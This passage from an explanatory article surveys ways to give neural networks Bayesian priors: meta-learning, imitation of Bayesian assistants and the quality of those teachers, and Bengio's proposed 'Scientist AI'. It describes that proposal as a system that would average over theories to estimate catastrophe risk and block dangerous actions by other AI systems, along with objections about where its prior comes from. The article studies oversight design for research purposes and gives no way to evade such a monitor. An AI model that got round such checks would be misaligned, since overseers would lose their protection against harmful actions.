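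Starting weights are part of an implicit prior in the sense used here, so the objection that nothing like a prior was transferred is too strong. But the experiments show that the network's new prior differs from the one the researchers wrote. It favours solutions that brief training can reach from the new starting weights, including rules that count correctly only up to a limit.

### Learning from a Bayesian's answers

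Another approach is to train a language model to imitate a Bayesian program's answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this, and it improved how the models updated their beliefs in recommendation and shopping tasks. In the flight recommendation task described earlier, Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the model trained this way only partly uses the beliefs that appear in its middle layers to make its recommendations.

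Training a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant can correct both its updating and its prior, but the model takes its prior from the assistant. If the assistant assumes that most users want cheap flights, the model will too. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) adds that successful imitation of a Bayesian assistant is evidence about behaviour on the tested tasks. To show that a model has a useful prior for a different subject, such as the constants in a physical system, researchers would have to specify that prior and test whether its uncertainty helps there.

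The teacher also has to be good. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared Bayesian teachers with an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the task was to work out a hidden circuit by asking questions, Llama succeeded within 18 turns in only 0.2% of its training episodes and chose the most informative question 30% of the time. In a task about film preferences, it succeeded 7.8% of the time and almost never asked the best question. The students that imitated Llama still had the lowest loss, because its choices were the easiest to predict. A low loss in this kind of training therefore shows only that the student has copied its teacher.

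### A system that explains instead of acting

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed basing a whole AI system on Bayesian inference. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations rather than pursue goals. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, with a preference for short ones. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

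Averaging over theories matters most when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a theory with 99% probability implies that an action is harmless, and a rival with 1% probability implies that it would be catastrophic. A system that uses only the more probable theory would predict no harm, while one that averages over both would estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

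One objection is that if the system uses a neural network's own prior, exact Bayesian inference should behave much like a very large ensemble of ordinary networks, so the Bayesian part would add little. Supporters reply that the ensemble might have to be enormous, and that a purpose-built method could need far less computation and may be easier to prove guarantees about. But a guarantee about the posterior protects people only if the prior gives the dangerous theory enough probability. The border pixels in the earlier experiments show how exact inference can go wrong when researchers choose a prior for convenience.

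The 2025 proposal was a research plan and did not include a trained system. That same year, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

### Sources, tests and costs

The approaches differ in where the prior comes from and in how much evidence there is for them:

| Approach | Source of the prior | Main tests | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative generalisation | People's judgements of plausibility | None of the full procedure | Unknown, but could fall short of ordinary training |
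| Meta-learning (McCoy and Griffiths) | A program written by researchers | 56 artificial languages and 8.5 million words of English | Large gain on artificial languages, small gain on English |
| Imitating a Bayesian assistant | The assistant's assumptions | Language models on recommendation and shopping tasks | Better updating on those tasks |
| Scientist AI | A preference for short theories | None in the 2025 proposal | Unknown, with extra computation for averaging |

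Existing tests suggest that a better prior need not make a network perform worse. Meta-learning never made the networks much worse at English, and TabPFN, which learned its prior from artificial data tables, is already in practical use. But the main difficulty may be finding the prior, which these tests avoid by using narrow subjects. McCoy and Griffiths could generate all their training languages with a 21-kilobyte program because a few operations define them, but nobody has a comparable program for what a careful person knows about dogs and photographers.
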